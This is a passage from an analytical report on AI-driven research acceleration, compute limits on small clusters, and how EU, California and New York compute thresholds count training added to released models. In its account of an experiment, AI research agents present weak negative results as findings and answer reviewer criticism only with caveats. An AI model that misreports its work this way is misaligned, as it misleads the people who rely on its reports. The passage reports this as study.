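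One estimate of what a point currently adds comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

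The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the effect, and cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Faster coding also raises total research effort by less than it raises each engineer's output, because experiments take as long as before.

But the threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency has risen tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which the fourfold claim would be enough to reach. Nobody can tell from public data whether the laboratories have reached the threshold, although the lower estimates of efficiency growth seem more likely to be right.

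Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to be worth more as models improve. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them, who work at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They list many reasons an acceleration might fade, but find none strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

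Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the chance closer to even. He objects to formulas in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, since no number of first-year students would match the best people in the field. In his version, AI must both become able to do more of the tasks in AI research and do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to humans limit progress. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover them all, with less compute for each.

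Improvements in the range of tasks and in efficiency each have their own returns parameter, and progress accelerates only if both parameters are above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks, based on the growing length of the tasks AI models can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency. The margins of error are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for the range of tasks and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both parameters were above 1 in 49% of his simulations.

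Tadepalli's calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the 49% applies only if that compute isn't a bottleneck. It is probably too high for someone with a fixed cluster. The calculation may be more useful as a reason to measure the speed of efficiency progress, which accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than any other input. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

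### What AI models contribute to research

Most of the evidence from inside the laboratories is their own, and they measure quite different things.

| Measure | Change | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
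| How often Claude did better than human researchers on research decisions | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs its internal coding models | A hundredfold over six months, as reported in July 2026 | OpenAI |

All four rose quickly, yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. That is consistent with the 26%, even though it rose from under 1%. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly, and it would have to be the half that delays the rest. The eightfold rise in code is also less significant than it seems, because writing code may not have been the slowest part of the research.

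OpenAI's figure shows how much the company is willing to spend on AI labour, which is some evidence that the labour is useful. It doesn't measure how much the labour speeds up research.

AI agents do best where a program can check the result. For example, they have beaten skilled people at speeding up the training of small language models. But Cunningham and colleagues describe a test on NanoGPT, one such model, in which an agent found the first improvements cheaply but soon ran out of ideas. Its progress roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars, while people kept improving the training speed at a steadier cost of about $2,500 in labour for each 1%. The agent's results come from a single run, so the exact point where they levelled off means little. But if the pattern is general, running more copies of the same model will bring much less than proportional gains.

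*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with two unpublished papers mentioned earlier, which tested the part of research that no program can score. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits and web access to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

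The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times, but mostly responded by adding caveats, even though the reviewers pointed out many of the problems the human authors later criticised. They also spent less than half of the $3,000, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

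Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. For now, the loop seems to work for engineering and for problems with a clear score, while people still have to choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed.

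### An open model as a research staff

A start-up with the 4,000 H100s of the earlier table could use half of them to run copies of Kimi K2.5 as researchers. Generating one token takes 2 × 32 × 10^9 = 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so at 40% utilisation one H100 could generate about 6,200 tokens a second. If the chips reach only a sixth of that rate, as in the RL clusters described earlier, each generates about 1,000 tokens a second, enough for about 20 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The 2,000 chips could then run about 41,000 copies around the clock. Long working sessions take up a lot of memory, which would reduce the number further.

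Even 10,000 copies would be a larger research staff than most companies have. But the other 2,000 chips would have to do all the experiments, and they perform only

2,000 × 3.4 × 10^19 ≈ 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day

An experiment with 1% of Kimi K2.5's pretraining compute takes 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 21 hours on those chips. The 41,000 copies would have to share roughly one such experiment a day, or each could use one H100 for 70 minutes a day. The start-up would do better to run fewer copies and more experiments, but even if all 4,000 chips ran experiments, it could complete only about two of this size a day. The same chips also have to train the improved model, which could occupy half of them for months.

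SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 275 times the start-up's computing capacity, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). With half of that capacity, SpaceXAI could run more than 300 of the same experiments a day. But for a model on the scale of Grok 4, an experiment with 1% of the training compute would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and SpaceXAI could run fewer than four a day. When experiments are scaled to the model each is trying to improve, the laboratory can run only about three times as many as the start-up. A small cluster can therefore be a reasonable place to do research on small models, but it can't be used to check whether the results hold for large ones.

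How far the laboratory pulls ahead depends on r. Suppose its extra compute makes its research ten times as fast, and both start with equally good methods. If the start-up needs a year for its first doubling of efficiency, the laboratory needs about five weeks. At r = 0.5, the laboratory's methods become at most ten times as efficient as the start-up's. At r = 1, they are 500 times as efficient after one year, and the ratio keeps growing. At r = 1.5, the laboratory finishes ten doublings in just over five months, before the start-up has finished one. If the loop were strong enough to accelerate on the start-up's fixed cluster, it would help the owner of a larger cluster far more.

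The start-up's best hope in that case is that the laboratory releases its models, since each new one would also be better at research. But a laboratory whose models do valuable research has a good reason to keep them to itself, or to release weaker versions.

Efficiency gains could still help the start-up considerably. In a year, 4,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If methods became ten times as efficient, a year's training would achieve what takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is as much compute as Grok 4 used. The start-up could then pretrain a larger model of its own and no longer depend on the size Moonshot AI chose. Better RL methods and faster inference software would also help with the downloaded weights, but a new architecture usually requires new pretraining.

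All this assumes that the new methods work on a small cluster. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, even brilliant new methods add nothing until the owner gets more chips. Real progress isn't that extreme, but they accept evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that work at large scale. Researchers with a fixed cluster would look for methods that suit it, as academic groups already do to some extent.

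### Physical limits

No value of r can make growth unlimited. A cluster of 4,000 H100s has 320 terabytes of fast memory and performs at most 4 × 10^18 16-bit operations a second. Improved methods can use that memory and speed much better, but they can't exceed them. If the cluster runs at 40% utilisation, better software can raise the number of useful operations a second at most 2.5-fold. Any larger gain has to come from getting the same result with fewer operations, and the number needed can't fall to zero.

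Experiments also take time. If a doubling of efficiency takes 50 experiments that each depend on the result of the one before, and each lasts 21 hours, the doubling can't take less than six weeks, however many copies of the model work on it. In the growth table, the tenth doubling at r = 1.5 already takes about that long. Smaller, faster experiments could shorten the doubling if they were informative enough. In medicine or chemistry, the model may also have to wait for a patient to recover or a reaction to finish.

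More chips would postpone these limits, but chips need power. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 terawatts. If all of it went to H100s, which need 1,450 watts each, it could run 2.4 billion of them. They would perform about 3 × 10^31 FLOP a year, some 60,000 times as much as Grok 4's training. By the estimate described earlier, delays in moving data also become an absolute barrier for a single training run at roughly this scale.

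Better chips will need less energy per operation, down to a physical minimum. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, a limit known as Landauer's principle. An H100 and its share of the other equipment use about 1.5 × 10^−12 joules per operation at peak speed, 500 million times as much. One operation involves erasing many bits, so the possible improvement is much smaller than 500 million-fold, but probably still large.

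Nobody knows how good a training method for the fixed cluster could be. The main evidence that current methods are far from the best possible is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and learns language from a tiny fraction of the text a model reads. The cluster's 4,000 H100s use as much power as 290,000 brains, but they work very differently from brains and may never come close to the same efficiency.

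## How compute thresholds in law count training added to a released model

A regulator who wants special rules for the most capable AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone can use them. Several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. If one company trains a model from scratch, applying the threshold is mostly arithmetic. When Cursor trains Moonshot AI's weights further, someone also has to decide whether Cursor's total includes the compute Moonshot used.

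### Why lawmakers count compute

A developer has to reserve chips for a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts. It learns how capable the model is only later. Under the EU's AI Act, developers therefore estimate the total compute before the main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold for the most advanced models, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

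Compute also roughly tracks capability. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, so a single threshold can replace two. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that companies should find this fairly easy to check.

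The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. Apertus, for example, was much weaker than Kimi K2.5 despite using slightly more compute. The EU deals with this by treating its thresholds as presumptions that other evidence can overturn, while California and New York use theirs as fixed definitions.

### The EU's two thresholds

The Commission considers a model "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, which would cost around $210,000 at the prices used earlier. According to The Stack, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this level by mid-2025. The providers of these models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

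The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, so a model that qualifies now may not qualify in a few years.

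Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission doesn't count a licence as free and open-source if it requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence requires one from large businesses that sell access to the model, so it probably doesn't qualify.

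### The one-third criterion

The AI Act says that someone can modify a model into a new one, but doesn't say when, as the law firm Orrick points out in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission's answer is that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. As an indication of that, it uses the one-third criterion:

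compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

A third of Kimi K2.5's pretraining compute is about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 640 H100s running for 90 days and cost $4.2 million. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training on a given quantity of new data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed amount would burden people who modify large models more than those who make the same change to small ones.

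Few modifiers use a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* on the guidelines that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Among the derived models compared earlier, further training added about 5% to the original model's compute for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Code Llama. It added nearly 60% for INTELLECT-3, which would exceed the threshold if the estimate of its compute is right. It added 300% for Composer 2 and about 570% for Composer 2.5.

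A modifier who passes the compute threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier takes on all the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't foresee the effects of such a large change.

The criterion never applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main pretraining run. Moonshot nearly doubled the pretraining compute when it turned Kimi K2 into K2.5, but the Commission may still treat the two as one model. This could affect the deadline, because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Moonshot released K2 in July 2025. Moonshot could argue that K2.5 inherits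 K2's extra time, while Cursor, which modified K2.5 as an outsider in 2026, gets none. The argument might fail, since *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, found that the Commission had only partly answered questions about modified older models.

Many developers don't publish how much compute they used to train their models. A modifier who can't be expected to know the base model's figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the base model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

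These substitutes are strict, since each is a third of the smallest amount of compute that would normally put the base model in its category. If the training compute of a model like Kimi K2.5 were unknown, the criterion would fall from 2.0 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or from $4.2 million to about $70,000. A modifier therefore has good reason to estimate the base model's training compute. For K2.5 it can multiply the published parameter and token counts, but Moonshot hasn't published a token count for Kimi K3. The earlier estimate for K3, 0.9 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, spans the systemic-risk threshold. A company that wants to retrain K3 and can't narrow this estimate would need to find out K3's legal status, because the substitute criterion differs a hundredfold between the two categories.

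The draft that the Commission opened for consultation in April 2025 was much stricter. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, it set the modifier's threshold at around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the threshold then proposed for general-purpose models. One rented H100 performs that much in 90 days for $6,500, so a hobbyist could have become a provider. The final text keeps the fraction but applies it to the original model's own compute, and uses a fixed amount only as the substitute. Orrick's comparison of the two versions describes the modifier's threshold as unchanged, which is true only of the fraction.

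The Commission also raised the general-purpose threshold, explaining that the smaller models in the draft's examples came from academic and non-profit research groups and weren't typical of the models the Act should cover. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the procedure for contesting a systemic-risk classification was also new.

The criterion seems not to have changed since. In May 2026 the European Commission still had the July 2025 version of the guidelines on its website. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but none of the changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* concerns compute thresholds. That article dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably a slip for 18 July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

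### What goes into the EU total

The European Commission says that a developer who starts from existing weights must count the compute used to train them toward the 10^25 threshold. EU law therefore uses the base model's compute twice, first as the benchmark for deciding whether the modifier is a provider, and then as part of the total that determines whether the modified model has systemic risk.

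The two tests can leave a gap. Suppose an open model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the low estimate for Kimi K3, and a company adds 2 × 10^24 in further training. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold, but the company isn't presumed to be a provider because it added only 22% of the original compute, and the original developer didn't do the extra training. Unless the Commission decides the change was significant anyway, nobody has to assess the risks of the new model.

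The total includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The attempts a model generates during RL are similar to these examples, so their compute probably counts too. The developer can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of separate reward models. If Cursor spent more than half of its research compute on experiments, as other developers do, most of the project's compute does not count toward the legal total.

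For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that "directly" contributes to updating the weights, and it is less clear whether that includes the compute used to write RL attempts. Writing attempts takes a quarter of the operations in RL, by the earlier count. Even if all of Cursor's added training had been RL and the Commission left that quarter out, Composer 2 would still have added 2.25 times the base's compute, almost seven times the criterion.

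Through distillation, a company can gain a great deal of capability from a closed model while adding very little to its own compute total. A developer who trains on a stronger model's answers must count the compute used to generate those answers, unless they are publicly available, but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also treats the total as cumulative.

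New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version took its definition almost word for word from California. The wording reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* counts the modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Lawyers at Davis Polk also conclude that both states add the compute used in later training to that of the original run.

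A modified model's compute therefore includes the compute used to train its base. Whether the modifier also takes on the legal duties is less clear. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the 10^26 definition. If only the developer's own compute counts, a company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier model has no duties. If the base's compute counts too, a student who fine-tunes such a model on one chip could be a frontier developer.

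The narrower reading seems more likely. California's legislature wrote, in findings reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", which suggests it didn't mean to cover every small modifier now. For New York, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers. Retraining a model's weights goes beyond those activities, so the exclusion doesn't settle whether a company that does so is a frontier developer. The question is still somewhat theoretical, because even Kimi K3 probably took less than a fifth of 10^26 FLOP to train.

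Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million, which a start-up could raise from investors before it has much revenue. That start-up would have to publish a transparency report about its model but would not have a large developer's additional duties.

The first version of New York's law also covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment removed that clause. If only the added training counted towards the cost, the clause would have missed cheap distillation such as the earlier example, in which training on 100,000 solutions took about $4,000 of compute.

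### Two abandoned American rules

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set a separate threshold for people who modified a model. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that level, the modified version would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill defined fine-tuning broadly as adjusting a trained model's weights. Continued pretraining and RL would therefore both have counted.

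SB 1047 would therefore have left fewer gaps in responsibility between a model's developer and those who modify it than current rules do. But it would also have made the publisher of a large open model partly responsible for what others did with it, which was one reason many open-source developers opposed the bill.

The US government took the opposite approach to open weights in the abolished AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have raised the level at which the controls began.

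### Composer 2 under each rule

The table uses the earlier estimates for Composer 2, a total of 1.2 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor added three-quarters.

| Rule | Threshold | Does the base's compute count? | Composer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, provider of a modified model | More than a third of the base's compute | Only as the yardstick | Nine times the criterion |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP in total | Yes | Probably above |
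| California and New York, frontier model | More than 10^26 operations in total | Yes | Below, at a quarter or less |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), fine-tuned model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million added to a covered model | Only to decide whether the base is covered | Not covered, because Kimi K2.5 is too small |

The result for the one-third criterion is the most reliable because it depends only on the compute share that Cursor stated, not on the estimated totals. Composer 2 would fall below the criterion only if the base model's true share were above 75%. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added 17 times the compute needed to meet the criterion.

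It is less certain that the models exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates for Composer 2 are above it, but either could be wrong by a factor of two, which could put the lower one below the threshold. Composer 2.5, at 1.9 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, is above it in almost every case. On the likelier estimate for Composer 2, Cursor's own training used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold without Moonshot's share. Counting inherited compute would matter far more for a company that added half of the base's compute to a model just below the threshold.

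Cursor could argue that a programming specialist isn't a general-purpose model, and its co-founder's remark about taxes and poems would support that. The European Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. But the Commission treats code as text, programming includes many kinds of task, and Composer was built from a general model and may still have some of that model's other abilities. Cursor would have a better case that Composer isn't among the most advanced models, although its programming scores are close to theirs.

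A model with private weights can still fall under the EU rules. The Commission considers a model to be on the market once its developer builds it into a product sold in the EU. It also counts a model as on the market if it is used only internally but is essential to a service for customers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) makes this point about models that companies never release.

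To cross the American threshold starting from Kimi K2.5, Cursor would have to add 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 16 times the base model's compute and would cost $200 million. The larger model that Cursor trained from scratch with SpaceXAI would cross the threshold without any inherited compute, at an estimated 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. SpaceXAI is also a frontier developer because of Grok 4. California includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so SpaceXAI easily passes the $500 million revenue test as part of SpaceX.

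### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose four unrelated groups train Kimi K2.5 one after another. Each downloads the previous group's weights, adds just under a third and publishes the result. If each group measures its third against the model it downloaded, the total grows by a factor of almost 4/3 each time:

(4/3)^4 ≈ 3.2

If each measures it against Kimi K2.5, every group adds the same amount:

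1 + 4 × 1/3 ≈ 2.3

| After | Measured against the previous model | Measured against Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| First group | 7.9 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Second group | 1.05 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Third group | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Fourth group | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

The total passes 10^25 with the second or third group's training, but no group has met the one-third criterion. If one company had done all this training, it would have become a provider under either calculation.

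The Commission refers only to "the original model" and doesn't discuss chains of modifications. Its wording slightly favours measuring against the previous model, because it contrasts the original model with the modified one, which suggests that "original" means the model before the change. Its reasoning, however, favours measuring against the first model in the chain. The Commission chose a relative threshold because larger models need more compute for the same modification, but Kimi K2.5 stays the same size however many groups train it. That reasoning therefore doesn't justify allowing the fourth group more than twice as much training as the first.

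Neither reading adds together the training done by different groups. The Commission could still step in, because the criterion is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. It could find that the fourth group's model differs significantly from the third's, or designate the model as having systemic risk. But it would first have to notice that the groups had built on one another's models, and the fourth group could fairly object that it had contributed only a quarter of the total. If a single company split its training into four parts to stay under the limit, the Commission would presumably count them together.

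Under the American definitions, a long enough chain would produce a frontier model. If each group measured against its predecessor, the tenth would take the total past 10^26. But on the narrower reading of "frontier developer", even the tenth group would have no duties, because its own share would be far below the threshold.

Nobody is known to have built such a chain. Four groups would spend about $27 million on compute if each measured its training against the previous model, and each would have to give its improvements away. Most outside modifications also use far less compute than the one-third threshold. It is more likely that two or three companies would make large modifications without ever thinking about the threshold.

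### Enforcement against an unknown modifier

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers if those discussions fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

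The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. More than 30 went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal discussions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, observed that the "simple" requests were less simple than their title suggested. The Commission is evidently willing to pursue companies that don't cooperate, at least when it knows who they are.

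The EU rules are hard to enforce against an anonymous group outside Europe. They apply wherever a provider is based, and most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, but somebody who uploads weights under a pseudonym won't appoint one. The website that hosts the file isn't the provider, because the Commission assigns that role to whoever developed the model and uploaded it. Even if the website removes the file, copies remain in circulation.

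The Commission would also struggle to prove how much compute the group had used. An expert can often tell from the weights that one model descends from another, but can't work out the number of FLOP from a large difference between the two sets of weights. A run of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP would leave other evidence, because someone has to rent out 640 H100s for three months. But those chips could be in any country, and the cluster would be slightly smaller than the 758 H100s at which the American rule on remote access begins to apply.

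State attorneys general in the United States would have the same difficulty. The RAISE Act covers models that operate in New York even if their developers are elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. To collect them, the attorney general needs an identifiable defendant, and collection is easier if that defendant has assets in the United States.

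Authorities can more easily reach a European company that builds a product on the anonymous model. That company has to follow the rules for AI systems, but the duties for the model itself normally stay with the anonymous group, which nobody can find. The exception is when the group has clearly excluded the EU market, for example by writing "not for use in the EU" on its download page. The European Commission then treats the company that brings the model into the EU as the provider, so it has a known company to hold responsible for the model.

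## Why fixed compute limits weaken, and proposals for stricter ones

A legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP stays the same each year, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. A model trained just below the threshold two years from now will therefore be more capable than one trained just below it today. The compute needed to match today's frontier models will also fall, eventually below the threshold. How soon that happens depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency rises, and estimates of that rate differ widely.

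### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers often express improvements in efficiency as a compute-equivalent gain. If old methods need compute C to reach some level of performance and new ones need C/f, the gain is f. For example, a developer who once needed 10^24 FLOP and now needs 2 × 10^23 has a gain of 5. Researchers can measure f directly, by training models with and without an improvement, or estimate it from records of models that others have trained.

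Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used such records for 2012 to 2023. They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues for the loss and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y_0))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y_0))

Y is the year of the model, Y_0 is a reference year, and g and h are the rates that best fit the data. The median estimate is that better pretraining methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 2.7 each year, usually rounded to three, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

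Some other methods give similar results. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also cites a study that tracked the falling prices of open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware and found about threefold a year.

Later estimates tend to be higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean it had stopped rising. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the existing estimates depend on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and relaxing some of those assumptions could change a result by almost a factor of ten. Most of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, it will spread more slowly to people who download models,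 because companies publish their methods more readily than their data.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through models from 2023 to 2025 that were at the frontier of compute efficiency when released, and estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year, including post-training. "Catch-up" means that the estimate is about the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached, which is also what matters for a fixed threshold.

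A commenter on the forum version, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, called this an overestimate. The commenter argued that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, that benchmark questions leak into training data, and that later models are more likely to have been trained in reasoning. The author replied that reasoning training is itself algorithmic progress, but acknowledged that such models may partly replace training compute with inference compute.

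The choice of test also affects how much of the improvement seems to come from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. If the target is hard, the old methods might need almost unlimited compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

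The time until a capability needs only a tenth of the compute is

12 months × log(10) / log(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

After a tenfold gain, the start-up with 4,000 H100s would need 73 days and $21 million, instead of $210 million, to reach a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP, and its training run would be far below the American threshold. After a hundredfold gain, the university with 300 H100s could reach the same capability in a little over three months. A legislature that takes two years to revise a threshold would roughly keep up at the slowest of these rates and fall far behind at the fastest.

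### Whether small clusters get the gains

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured progress is available only to those who train at large scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature add less than another factor of ten, so the total gain is less than 100-fold.

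The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains gave 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the baseline.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimate that the change from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. The two changes make up 88% of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and both have a greater effect in larger runs.

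Developers' compute budgets grew about fourfold a year over the same period, so some of the apparent progress over time may be due to larger budgets. Someone who stayed at a small scale would have gained less than 100-fold in eleven years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take at least five and a half years instead of two.

This offers some reassurance to regulators who worry about hobbyists, and it means that algorithmic progress has favoured those with large clusters. The implications for start-ups are less clear. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Apertus, and any conclusion about larger models is extrapolation. A run of 10^25 FLOP is far larger than any of these experiments, so a start-up that can afford one may get most of the gains a laboratory does.

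### What a training count leaves out

Training compute totals don't include inference compute unless the developer uses the outputs for training. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains on complex tasks in maths, software engineering and science when models can use more compute before answering. Users can get these gains by paying for more inference compute, without changing the model's weights.

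Suppose Kimi K2.5 solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and a program can check the answers. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

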